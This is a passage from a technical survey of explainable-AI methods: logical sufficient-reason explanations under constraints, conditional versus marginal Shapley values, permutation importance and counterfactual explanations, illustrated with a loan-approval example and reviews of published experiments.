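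Changing the distribution can have the same effect as adding the constraint. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey also defines sufficiency as a probability of 1 that the output stays the same, assuming that the features are independent and all their values are equally likely. Every combination of values then has a positive probability, so this definition agrees with the one above. If the probability is instead computed under the loan population's real distribution, the definition agrees with the one under the constraint.

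### Too many reasons

Constraints can give a decision a huge number of abductive explanations. The following loan example is adapted from Cooper and Amgoud. Suppose a model approves anyone whose record has a "good payer" flag, and the flag is on exactly when the person paid at least 10 of their last 20 bills on time. For someone who paid all 20 on time, the flag is an abductive explanation, but so is each of the 184,756 possible sets of 10 bills. Without the constraint that connects the bills to the flag, none of those sets would suffice.

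Cooper and Amgoud remove the surplus using coverage, the set of possible inputs that meet a reason's conditions. They discard a reason if its coverage lies strictly inside that of another sufficient reason for the same decision. The flag covers everyone who paid any ten bills, so it replaces all 184,756 sets. In the original loan model, "high income, no default" covers one possible combination. "Job, no default" covers that combination and one other, so only "job, no default" remains.

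This compares which people each reason covers, not just how many. If two reasons each cover somebody the other misses, both remain, even if one covers far more people.

Coverage alone doesn't guarantee simplicity. In the stricter model, "job, high income, no default" has the same coverage as "high income, no default", so comparing their coverage eliminates neither. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define a minimal version of their explanation, which has no unnecessary features, and a preferred version, which also keeps only one of any group of reasons with identical coverage. Among the kinds of explanation they compare over all possible inputs, only the preferred version has all seven properties they want, including that every decision has an explanation and that no explanation makes another redundant.

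However, a reason with wide coverage may cite features that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model approves anyone with a salary or a pension, and the data also include a "regular income" feature that is true of exactly those people. For an applicant with a salary, "regular income" covers everyone that "salary" covers, and pensioners too. The method would therefore discard "salary" and keep "regular income", even though the model uses "salary" and not "regular income". That may suit an applicant who wants a general rule, but it would mislead a developer looking for a fault.

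Finding these explanations is also harder. One has to rule out counterexamples to show that a reason suffices, and then find an input that disqualifies each rival to show that no other reason has wider coverage. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this coverage test is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class that researchers believe is harder than co-NP. With $n$ features, their method needs $n$ of these tests and $2n$ ordinary solver calls to find one minimal explanation.

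### Learning constraints from data

Someone who doesn't know the constraints could infer them from data, which Cooper and Amgoud suggest as future work, but an inferred constraint may be false. If a small sample contains no employed high earner with a past default, a program might infer that high earners never default. That would make "high income" an abductive explanation on its own, even though the model doesn't use income.

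The extreme case is to allow only the inputs in a sample. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) shows how this affects abductive and contrastive explanations, using an example with four yes/no features. When the sample contains seven of the 16 combinations, feature 1 is an abductive explanation by itself, and features 1 and 2 together are a contrastive one. When the sample contains all 16, features 1 and 2 together are an abductive explanation, and feature 2 is a contrastive one by itself.

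Abductive explanations computed from a sample are called optimistic because further data may show that they need more features, but never fewer. Contrastive explanations are called pessimistic because further data may show that they need fewer features, but never more. Constraints inferred from data introduce the same bias whenever they wrongly exclude real inputs.

Samples are still attractive because they make the computation easy and work with a black box. The method of Marques-Silva and colleagues starts by listing, for each sampled input with a different output, the features in which it differs from the explained input. For our applicant and the original loan model, this gives four lists:

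| Refused applicant | Differs from our applicant in |
|---|---|
| Job, high income, default | Default |
| Job, low income, default | Income, default |
| No job, low income, no default | Job, income |
| No job, low income, default | Job, income, default |

A reason suffices on the sample if it includes at least one feature from every list. The algorithm starts with all the features and counts how many are in each list. It then drops features one at a time, updating the counts, and restores any feature whose removal brings a count to zero.

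If the algorithm tries to drop the job first, it succeeds and ends with "high income, no default", but if it tries to drop the income first, it ends with "job, no default". The order in which it tries the features decides whether the applicant gets the broader or the narrower reason.

With $s$ sampled inputs and $n$ features, this method takes on the order of $sn$ steps, while the earlier method takes $sn^2$. For 10,000 inputs and 30 features, that is roughly 300,000 steps instead of 9 million. Cooper and Amgoud's method for finding a coverage-based explanation from a sample takes on the order of $s^2n^2$ steps, or roughly 90 billion in the same example.

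The lists also yield all the contrastive explanations quickly, since there can be no more contrastive explanations than sampled inputs. Listing all the abductive explanations can be much harder. If 20 lists contain two features each and no feature appears twice, there are $2^{20}$ ways to choose one from each, which gives about a million abductive explanations. Finding one with the fewest features is NP-hard even for a sample.

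### Explanations that contradict each other

Suppose a lender can approve applicants, refuse them or refer them to an adviser. In a sample of three people, it approves one with a job and no default, refuses one with a job and a default, and refers one with no job and no default. On this sample, the only abductive explanation for the refusal is "default", and the only one for the referral is "no job". Someone with no job and a default would fit both explanations but can get only one response, so at least one of the explanations is wrong.

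In *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023) show that no method that selects among a sample's abductive explanations can always satisfy both success and coherence. Success means that every sampled input gets an explanation, and coherence means that explanations for different outputs never fit the same input. The lender's case is enough to prove this, because any method has to leave somebody without an explanation or allow the contradiction.

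Amgoud and colleagues define coherence over all combinations of feature values, so their result applies even when the only conflicts involve impossible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud treat two explanations as conflicting only if some possible input fits both.

Amgoud and colleagues propose methods that guarantee coherence by leaving some inputs unexplained. They treat each reason as an argument for an output, and two arguments attack each other if they support different outputs but could fit the same input. They form sets of arguments that don't attack each other, where every argument left out of a set is attacked by at least one argument in it. A cautious method uses only the arguments that appear in all these sets. In the lender example, one set contains the reasons for approval and refusal and the other contains the reasons for approval and referral, so this method gives an explanation only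 to the approved person.

In experiments on five datasets, the cautious method explained none of the inputs. A less cautious method, which considers only the sets with the most arguments, explained 40% to 60% of them. Another, which considers the sets that cover the most inputs, explained 14% to 96%.

Amgoud and colleagues also measured how common attacks are by listing every combination of feature values and keeping a random portion as the sample. Even when the sample held half of all combinations, on every dataset fewer than 4% of the arguments were free from attack. With 93.75% of the combinations, the share was between 39% and 67%. They recognise that some of these attacks may involve only impossible inputs.

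They interpret the unattacked share as the share of correct explanations, but it can be too low or too high. It can be too low because an attack shows that one of two reasons is wrong, so the other may be right. It can be too high because an unattacked reason can also be wrong. Coherence therefore removes contradictions but doesn't guarantee that the remaining explanations match the model. For example, if a sample contains an employed person whom the loan model approves and an unemployed person whom it refuses, neither with a default, the abductive explanations are "job" and "no job". These never conflict, but "job" is wrong for employed people with a default.

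### Trading size for error

Insisting on a perfect guarantee can make a reason too long to be useful. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, instead limit the explanation to $k$ features and look for the smallest error

$$\varepsilon(S) = \Pr_z[f(z) \neq f(x) \mid z_S = x_S]$$

This is the share of inputs whose output differs from that of $x$, among those that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. It equals one minus the rule's precision, so it too depends on the distribution.

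Adding a feature to an approximate reason can increase its error, whereas an exact reason stays sufficient when features are added. Suppose a model approves everyone except people who have a mortgage and no job, and all four combinations are equally likely. For an applicant with a mortgage and a job, an explanation with no features has an error of 1/4. Adding "mortgage" raises the error to 1/2, and adding "job" as well reduces it to zero. A search that adds or drops one feature at a time can therefore miss the best explanation.

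If the model is a known logical circuit, the general problem is NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard. It requires searching through possible sets of features, as in NP problems, and, for each set, counting the inputs that keep the same output. Koriche and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

Their method queries the black box on random inputs and has a solver find the rule with at most $k$ conditions that best matches its answers. They guarantee that the explanations' average error is at most that of the best short rule plus a margin. With 60 features, five conditions and 95% confidence, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 4,800 queries. The 1,000 samples in their main comparison give a margin of about 22 points.

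They point out that the guarantee covers the average error, not the error for each input. Suppose a model approves 1% of applicants, and no short rule can capture which ones. Explanations could then have an error of 1% for refusals and 99% for approvals, but the average would be only about 2%.

The method was tested on neural networks trained on 25 datasets. With rules limited to five conditions, its error was below 20% on 20 datasets and ranged from 2% to 66% across all 25. Its error was lower than that of Anchors on every dataset, and a faster version that simplifies the problem had lower error than Anchors on 24. Anchors took less than a second per explanation, while the full version reached or nearly reached its one-minute limit on 16 datasets. When time ran out, the solver returned the best rule it had found.

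The size of this advantage on real data is uncertain, because Koriche and colleagues measured error on inputs whose yes/no features were set uniformly at random. They had divided each numerical attribute into three ranges. If each range becomes one yes/no feature, a real input has exactly one "yes" among the three, so only three of the eight combinations are possible. The iris dataset has four such attributes, so only about 2% of its random test inputs would be possible. Koriche and colleagues also report that some of Anchors' rules gave a different output from the model's for the input being explained. The definition of an anchor excludes this, so part of the advantage may come from the software.

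### Widening the ranges

When features are numerical, an abductive explanation with exact values, such as "height 180 cm and age 56", covers very few people. Rocha Filho and colleagues replace the values with ranges while still guaranteeing the same output. An earlier method widened each range in small steps, which was slow, and with larger steps it could stop too soon. Their first method, Onestep, uses optimisation to find the nearest value at which the output could change and sets the range's limit just before it.

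Onestep handles features in order, so widening the first feature's range can leave little room to widen the others. Suppose a model approves applicants whose two scores, each between 0 and 10, add up to at least 10. For an applicant with scores of 5 and 9, Onestep lowers the minimum for the first score to 1 because the second score is still fixed at 9. The second score must then stay at 9 or above. If the scores are spread evenly, this explanation covers 9% of applicants.

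Their second method, Twostep, widens each range part of the way on a first pass and finishes on a second. If the first pass widens each range halfway, this applicant's explanation becomes "first score at least 2, second score at least 8", which covers 16%. But for someone with scores of 9 and 3, Twostep's explanation covers about 19%, compared with 21% for Onestep's.

The results on 12 datasets were similarly mixed. The largest average gain for neural networks was 72.6%, on a dataset about types of glass, but this was an increase from only 1.5 inputs covered to 2.5. On a dataset of 1,372 banknotes, the average rose from about 25 inputs to 34. On the five datasets with the most features (13 to 34), explanations from both methods covered almost no inputs besides the one they explained. Twostep also took longer, averaging between 4 and 5 seconds on the slowest dataset instead of 1.9.

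Impossible inputs may be one reason for the narrow ranges. Rocha Filho and colleagues constrain the inputs only by a minimum and maximum value for each feature. A range therefore has to stop before any counterexample within those limits, even if no real case would have that combination of values. Adding known constraints between features could remove some of these counterexamples and widen the ranges.

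They also generated 100 altered copies of each input to test coverage where real data were scarce. For breast cancer, Twostep covered more copies than Onestep in 136 cases, compared with two cases when they counted real inputs. But each feature in those copies differed from the original by at most a thousandth of its full range, so the result is little evidence of whether an explanation would apply to another patient.

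## Shapley values: real inputs or all inputs

Shapley values give every feature a number for how much it contributed to one output, whereas a logical explanation either includes a feature or leaves it out. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee made them popular in machine learning with SHAP in 2017.

### The formula and the gap in it

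For a model, the features are the team and the output is what they earn. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which this happens, so $\phi_i$ is the average change over every order in which the features could become known. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Shapley proved that only this division satisfies a short list of axioms, which is much of the method's appeal.

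But a model can't run on half an input, so $v(S)$ depends on how one fills in the unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as often the most consequential choice in the method. There are two main options:

- The conditional version takes the unknown values from people who share the applicant's known values, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. It respects the data distribution and uses only real inputs.
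- The marginal version takes them from anyone in the population, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. It mixes one person's values with another's, and the result may be impossible.

Papers also call the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold", and the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold".

The approved loan applicant has a job, a high income and no past default. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the model's output for her is 1 and the average output is 1/3, which leaves 2/3 to divide among her features. The table shows $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of known features.

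| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Job | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High income | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| No default | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Job, high income | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Job, no default | 1 | 1 |
| High income, no default | 1 | 2/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when income is known and employment status is not. In that case, the conditional version fills in employment status from other high earners, all of whom have jobs. The marginal version fills it in from the whole population, so one query in three describes an unemployed high earner, whom the model rejects.

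With three features, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to a feature's contribution when it comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two features it could follow in second place. In the conditional version, learning the income first raises the output from 1/3 to 1/2, which contributes 1/18. Learning it straight after "no default" raises the output from 2/3 to 1, which contributes another 1/18. In every other order the job is already known and the income adds nothing, so its value is 1/9. The same calculation gives the rest:

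| Version | Job | High income | No default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Marginal | 1/4 | 0 | 5/12 | 2/3 |

Computing Shapley values from only real inputs gives income as much credit as job, although the model never uses income. Logical constraints had a similar effect when they made "high income, no default" a sufficient reason for approval. Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake to credit a feature the model doesn't use.

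### The case for real inputs

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends the conditional version, partly by considering models that differ only on inputs that never occur. Suppose another lender approves anyone with no default who has a job or a high income. Every high earner has a job, so this lender makes the same decision as the first about every real applicant, and the conditional values are the same for both models. Unlike the first, however, it would approve an unemployed high earner with no default, which matters to an auditor but not to an applicant. This changes the marginal values for our applicant from 1/4, 0 and 5/12 to 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9.

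A developer can exploit the same gap to hide a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The fine-tuned network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

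Frye and colleagues conclude that the marginal version can hide a bias that the two networks share. The experiment is a good reason not to take a marginal value of zero as proof of fairness. But a conditional value above zero doesn't prove that a model uses sex, just as the 1/9 for income doesn't prove that the loan model uses income. Sex could get some conditional credit in any model that uses an input that differs between men and women, even if using that input is fair.

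Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known right answer, using 10,000 generated points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector separated the outliers from the other points perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the five largest Shapley values.

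The marginal version was wrong about a quarter of the time with the least noise and two-thirds of the time with the most. The conditional version was wrong far less often. The marginal version filled in features from other points, which often mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1 and turned ordinary points into outliers. However, the right answer came from how the data were generated, not from how the detector worked. The result is therefore evidence that the conditional version explains why a point is unusual, which may not be what a developer debugging the detector wants to know.

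If a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the conditional $v(S)$ equals the true probability of the outcome given the known features. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These agreed with the conditional values for the original forest. Conditional values therefore measure how informative each feature is about the outcome, which is partly a fact about drug use as well as about the forest.

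### The case for all inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal version on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real features from the values someone enters into the model. In the loan population, a high income requires a job, but the model would still return an output if a clerk entered a high income and no job.

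The entered values cause the output. To find the effect of one value, we should set it and leave the others as they were. Setting the income to "high" on the form doesn't affect whether anyone has a job, so we should still draw the job value from the whole population, as in the marginal version. This argument doesn't require knowing how jobs and incomes affect each other in the world.

Janzing and colleagues' main example is a model with two features that always match and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average, and this 1/2 is divided between the features. The conditional version gives 1/4 to each, while the marginal version gives the full 1/2 to the first. Janzing and colleagues consider it a plain failure to credit a feature the model ignores.

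SHAP's creators defined it with conditional averages but approximated these with marginal averages, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averages were the right choice all along, and that attempts to estimate the conditional averages more accurately therefore make SHAP worse.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They fitted or simulated linear models, in which feature $j$ has a coefficient $\alpha_j$, and compared each Shapley value with $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The marginal version came closer on simulated data and on movement data from smartphones. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals this quantity by definition, so its only errors came from sampling. The conditional version was marked wrong because it measures a different quantity.

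The causal argument correctly describes what a function does with its inputs, but some of a trained model's outputs may be accidental. If a neural network learned our loan rule from the six real combinations, the data would not determine its output for an unemployed high earner with no default. Assuming the network refuses everyone with a default, the marginal value of our applicant's income would be 0 if it refused that impossible person and 1/9 if it approved them.

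### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two versions should depend on what the user wants to explain. The marginal version is "true to the model", and the conditional version is "true to the data".

Marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ when features are correlated. In the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the marginal values for an input of all 1s are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. With a correlation of 0.99, the conditional values for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both about 2.5, although the coefficient of $x_3$ is 50% larger than that of $x_2$.

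A conditional explanation can even credit features the model never received. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. It used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation anyway, it received credit and the importance of the other features fell. This could help show that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out, though Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis could too. It also means that someone can change the scores by changing the list of features to explain, without altering the model.

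Chen and colleagues tested the marginal version on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. A logistic regression predicted the risk of default, and each version ranked the features for every applicant. The researchers then set the top-ranked features to their average values one at a time, up to ten, and measured how much the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much more with the marginal ranking.

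The marginal version had a built-in advantage in this test. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly the size of its marginal value, so no other ranking could have done better. The test also changed each feature on its own, whether or not a real applicant could do that. It shows that marginal values predict how the model's output changes when someone edits the inputs, which is useful to an applicant only if she can actually make the same changes.

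The conditional version was tested more independently. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes at every position in the list because it gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped, which is useful to a biologist choosing genes to study next.

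The marginal version also found more of the true genes with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, than with the lasso. A biologist can therefore account for correlations when choosing the model instead of when explaining it.

Chen and colleagues think that most uses of explainable AI aim to explain the model, which favours the marginal version. Their distinction is convincing for the biologist and for a developer looking for a fault. It is less helpful to a lender who wants to explain only how the model treats real applicants. Conditional values would partly reflect the correlation between jobs and incomes, while marginal values would include the model's decisions about people who don't exist.

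### Shuffling a feature

The same dispute arose over permutation importance, an older and simpler score that Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. To score a feature, one shuffles its values among the people in a dataset and measures how much the model's error increases:

$$\text{VI}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[L(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})) - L(y_i, f(x_i))\right]$$

Here $L$ is the error on one case, $y_i$ is the true outcome and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is person $i$'s input with a shuffled value for feature $j$. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

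When the score is used to summarise a fixed model, whether to vary features separately depends on the purpose, much as Chen and colleagues argue. But scientists often use the score to estimate how much a feature matters in the world. Hooker and colleagues show that varying features separately can bias this estimate, because the model has to extrapolate to regions with little or no data.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, demonstrates the bias with ten simulated features with known coefficients. The first five have equal coefficients, and the first two of these have a correlation of 0.9. With 2,000 observations, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient 20% larger. Linear models kept the right order, so the problem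 requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

Suppose a random forest is trained on data in which the outcome depends only on feature 1, but features 1 and 2 nearly always rise together. Shuffling feature 2 can pair a low value of feature 1 with a high value of feature 2, a combination that never occurs in the training data. For that input, each tree averages the outcomes of real cases that lie elsewhere. Some trees use cases in which both features are low, and others use cases in which both are high. The forest's prediction therefore changes with feature 2, which makes feature 2 appear important. Testing a model on unreal inputs can thus mislead anyone trying to explain how it behaves on real ones.

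One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among similar people. In the loan population, we could shuffle income among people with the same job status and default record. Every resulting input is real and no decision changes, so income correctly scores zero. An explanation can therefore use only real inputs without crediting an unused feature. Conditional Shapley values credit income because they count what it reveals about the job when the job is unknown.

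However, this kind of shuffling lowers the measured importance of job status. Shuffling job status freely changes 2/9 of the loan model's decisions on average. Shuffling it only among people with the same income and default record changes 1/6, because every high earner has a job, so shuffling among them changes nothing. The reduction grows with the correlation between features. For a linear model with two normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9, each feature keeps only 19% of the importance it would have if they were independent. Both can look unimportant even if removing the pair would ruin the predictions, so Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs together as a check.

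Another remedy is to retrain the model after dropping or shuffling the feature. Hooker and Mentch compared this with ordinary permutation importance on bicycle rental data. Temperature appeared important under the ordinary score but quite unimportant after retraining. Hooker and colleagues favor combining the two remedies by replacing the feature with realistic values and then retraining. But retraining replaces the model the user asked about, so the result shows whether a model could predict well without temperature rather than how much the existing one relies on it.

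These remedies all need at least one extra model, either for the outcome or for the feature, which is why Hooker and colleagues say there is "no free variable importance." Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three replacements in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Two transform the features to a normal distribution, which makes it easier to generate realistic substitutes. The third restricts the points used in accumulated local effects plots, which add up the changes in a model's output over small steps in a feature. They report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

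### Versions in between

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It takes the same samples as the marginal version, discards those outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic inputs, and averages the rest. The paper proves that ManifoldShap approximates the marginal values best among value functions that are robust on $\mathcal{Z}$. Roughly, a value function is robust on $\mathcal{Z}$ if models that behave similarly inside the region get similar explanations, whatever they do outside it.

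In the loan example, if $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only the six real combinations, ManifoldShap discards every unemployed high earner and gives our applicant the conditional values, including 1/9 for income. If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains all eight, it gives the marginal values, so neither choice produces a compromise between the two. If the population included a few unemployed high earners, the credit for income would depend on whether the user considered them common enough to include in $\mathcal{Z}$.

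Asymmetric Shapley values offer another solution, based on knowledge of cause and effect. They average only over orders in which causes become known before their effects. If having a job is a cause of having a high income, three of the six orders remain. The conditional version then gives our applicant 2/9 for the job, 0 for the income and 4/9 for having no default. It uses only real inputs and gives no credit to the unused feature. But this result depends on getting the causal order right. If someone put income before job, the income would get 2/9 and the job would get nothing.

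*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends asymmetric values for data with very many features, such as genes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead keeps all the orders and models how changing one feature would affect the others in the world. It also divides each feature's effect into direct and indirect parts. For example, if the loan model used income instead of the job, the job would get some indirect credit for making a high income possible. An applicant may want to know this, but the explanation would then depend on a theory of the labour market as well as on the model.

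### Estimating the conditional version

Conditional values were easy to calculate for the loan model because the whole population fits in six rows. In real data, an applicant's combination of known values may be unique. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which gives a formula for the unknown features. Even then, an exact calculation has to consider every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets.

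Frye and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network to estimate $v(S)$. The first generates realistic values for the unknown features, and the second predicts the model's output directly from the known features. The researchers measured the squared difference between the estimated $v(S)$ and the model's output for the complete input. This error can't reach zero, since the known features don't fully determine the output.

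On the drug data, where the best possible error was 0.0436, the marginal version had an error of 0.0634, the generator 0.0536 and the direct network 0.0441. The direct network also had the lowest error on the three other datasets and needed about a tenth as many queries as the generator. But it has to be retrained for every model. It is also a surrogate, so errors in its imitation of the model become errors in the explanation.

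*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models already trained on many tables of data to make these estimates. It describes the conditional version as standard in Shapley-based explanation. However, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common packages use the marginal version, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree-based models, use it by default. A user who doesn't check this setting will probably get scores that depend on unreal inputs.

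Conditional scores have also lacked reliable confidence intervals. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* provides them only for marginal scores and leaves conditional scores to future work. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides them for a conditional score of a feature's importance across the population.

### Short lists and averages

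A Shapley explanation gives a number for every feature, so explaining a model with 100 features produces 100 numbers. The usual way to simplify it is to show only the largest. For our applicant, the top two marginal values account for the whole 2/3. The top two conditional values account for 5/9, or 83% of the 2/3, and job and income tie for second place. A lender who broke the tie in favour of income would explain the approval with "no default" and "high income" and leave out the job.

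Correlated features make this worse. If a dataset contains three identical copies of a feature, the conditional version gives each a third of the credit, and all three may rank too low to be included even though the information they share is the most important. Scoring the copies as a single feature would avoid this.

In images, though, the conditional version can be easier to read. When Frye and colleagues explained a network that recognises handwritten digits, the conditional values concentrated on the pen strokes, while the marginal values were weaker and more scattered. The marginal version mixes in pixels from other digits, and the network then made sensible predictions only when nearly all the pixels were known.

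Users may still find explanations built from unrealistic samples easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws each unknown feature separately, which produces even more impossible inputs than the marginal version does.

Each explanation also applies to only one input, so researchers average Shapley values over many inputs to get a more general one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces uses of this kind to work from 1987 and 2001 that divided the overall fit of a linear regression among its features.

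In the loan model, positive and negative values cancel, so a plain average gives every feature a score of zero. Chen and colleagues average the absolute Shapley values instead. Frye and colleagues average each feature's contribution to the model's probability for the correct answer, so that the total measures accuracy.

With this second kind of average, the marginal version can give a feature a negative score. In one simulation by Frye and colleagues, sicker patients get more treatment and are more likely to die, but treatment slightly reduces the risk of death at any given level of sickness. The marginal score for treatment was negative, which would suggest the model predicts better without it. The score gave too much weight to rare combinations, such as mild disease with intensive treatment. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative marginal score in real data on abalone, where several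 size and weight measurements are closely correlated. The conditional scores stayed positive in both cases.

For the loan model, averaging the sizes over the six real combinations gives these scores:

| Version | Job | Income | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 7/36 | 2/36 | 12/36 |
| Marginal | 8/36 | 0 | 12/36 |

The two versions differ much less on average than they did for our applicant. Her conditional explanation gives income as much credit as the job, but on average income gets less than a third as much. A lender who checked only the averages might wrongly decide that the choice of version hardly matters for the explanation it sends her.

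## Counterfactual explanations: few changes, plausible changes, changes that serve many people

A counterfactual explanation gives a refused loan applicant a changed version of her input that the model would approve. It shows what would have got her the loan, whereas Shapley values show how much each feature counted against her. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea to machine learning. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have offered it if they had earned £45,000. Unlike a contrastive explanation, a counterfactual explanation includes the feature's new value.

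Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations with European data protection law in mind. A company can give one without disclosing how its model works, and an applicant can use it without understanding the model.

A single counterfactual is simple but hardly general, because it describes only the applicant's own input and the changed one. It doesn't guarantee that the lender would approve the applicant at an income of £50,000, or that £45,000 would be enough for anybody else.

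### Finding the nearest changed input

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the person's input and $y'$ the desired output. Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. The search finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. It uses the same optimisers that train neural networks. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, which can give the user alternatives.

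The distance formula has a large effect on the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For one white student with a below-average predicted grade, they searched for changes that would raise the prediction to average. The table shows the results for three distance formulas.

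| Distance | Grade average (actually 2.7) | LSAT score (actually 18.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is impossible, since US grade averages normally stop at about 4. Grades vary over a much smaller range than LSAT scores, so a huge change in grades counts as small unless the distance is adjusted for scale. The third answer, which changes only one feature, comes from the version Wachter and colleagues recommend. This version divides each absolute difference by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of its values from their median. Minimizing a sum of absolute differences tends to leave many features unchanged, just as the lasso tends to set many coefficients to zero.

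The MAD can be zero, however. Two-thirds of the loan population have a job, so the median person has one and the median distance from that value is zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so yes/no features like this need separate treatment.

In the law school example, the search also returned impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data code it as 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by searching once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The counterfactuals for black students then changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race is irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the output. An auditor who sees only the shortest counterfactual could therefore miss discrimination.

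### Few changes or a possible person

For our approved applicant with a job, a high income and no past default, removing the job alone would lead to a refusal. As with contrastive explanations, a realistic counterfactual has to remove the high income too.

Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent. They argue that people will often use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and explain. The argument works well when, for example, a clerk has recorded an employed high earner as unemployed and changing only the employment status corrects the record, but less well for someone who wants to know what could actually happen to her.

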